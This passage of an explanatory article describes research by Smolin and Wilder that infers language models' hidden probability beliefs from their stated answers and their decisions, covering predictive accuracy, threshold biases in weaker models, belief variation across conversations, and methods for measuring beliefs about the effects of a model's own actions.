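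The decisions alone would not determine the scale of z, so Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability a model gives as its numerical answer equals z on average. The organ example above uses an answer in the same way. If a model overstated every probability, the estimates of z would also be too high, but the estimated thresholds would shift to compensate and the fit would be just as good.

The researchers estimated the curves on some cases and tested them on new ones. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (guessing gives 0.5), and by R², the share of the variation in responses that the predictions explain.

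The most capable of the nine models had concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60 and 90 per cent. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves hardly changed the predictions, so one number per case was enough to describe what these responses had in common.

The hidden belief also predicted kinds of decisions that the researchers had left out of the fitting. They fitted the rule on two of the three ways of presenting the stakes, or on two of the three domains, and predicted decisions in the third. The best models remained highly predictable, and a single stated probability from these models achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all their other responses together. Asking once therefore measures the belief of such a model well, but works much less well for a weak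 model.

The weak models' choices still followed the hidden belief to some extent, but their thresholds depended on how the question presented the stakes. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. An observer who saw only the bets and didn't allow for this reluctance would underestimate the probabilities the models believed. The most capable models showed little reluctance, and their thresholds were close to those in the instructions.

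A model's belief can also vary from one conversation to another. The researchers had two models reason through a case in writing five times, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. In most of their tests, about half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. Decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities sampled after the same reasoning as the decision. McFadden's point about a clinician whose values fluctuate and a population of clinicians with fixed values applies here. A belief inferred from many conversations may be an average over instances of the model that reached different conclusions.

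### Beliefs about the model's own actions

Most of these questions concern facts that the model's decision cannot change, such as whether a patient it diagnoses has heart disease or whether a player it votes against is a werewolf. The experiments domain comes closer to measuring a perceived effect. In one case, some participants read a news story about rising share prices and others read one about mobile phone networks, and the model had to predict which group would say blue-collar workers were doing better. Because participants were assigned at random, the model's prediction expresses a belief about a treatment effect.

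The stated probability that one condition scores higher is a belief about the sign of the effect, but choices may also depend on its size. Suppose a model assigns a 60 per cent chance to condition A scoring 0.1 higher than B and a 40 per cent chance to A scoring 0.3 lower. It should state a 60 per cent probability that A scores higher, but the expected difference is −0.06, so it should prefer B when asked which condition will produce the larger response. A researcher who tracked only the stated probability could mistake this for an inconsistency.

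The researchers in those experiments also carried out the treatments, while the model only commented on them. A model that runs a simulated transplant ward has to predict the results of its own interventions, often several steps ahead. Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions and left other kinds of task to future work. Their prompts told the models to reason before answering. If a model works out a probability in its reasoning and then applies the stated rule, its decisions will match its stated beliefs, but they may not match when it isn't asked to reason first.

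Neither Yamin and colleagues' first test nor the one for emergency doctors works for decisions that change the outcome. The observer could solve this by recording the model's choice and then choosing the treatment by coin flip. For example, the model might state an effect of +0.10 for a group of patients. If the transplant actually adds 0.15 among those the model chose to treat and 0.05 among those it did not, the model's choices contain information about the effect that its answer omits. Hospitals could rarely do this, but a simulator can repeatedly run both treatments from the same starting point.

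The either-or goals from the previous section would allow a more direct comparison. The observer could ask the program what proportion of sicker patients survive with a transplant, then find the number of survivors at which it switches goals. If the program answers 75 per cent but always switches at about 65 per cent of the patients, however many the goal covers, it is acting on a lower survival rate than the one it states.
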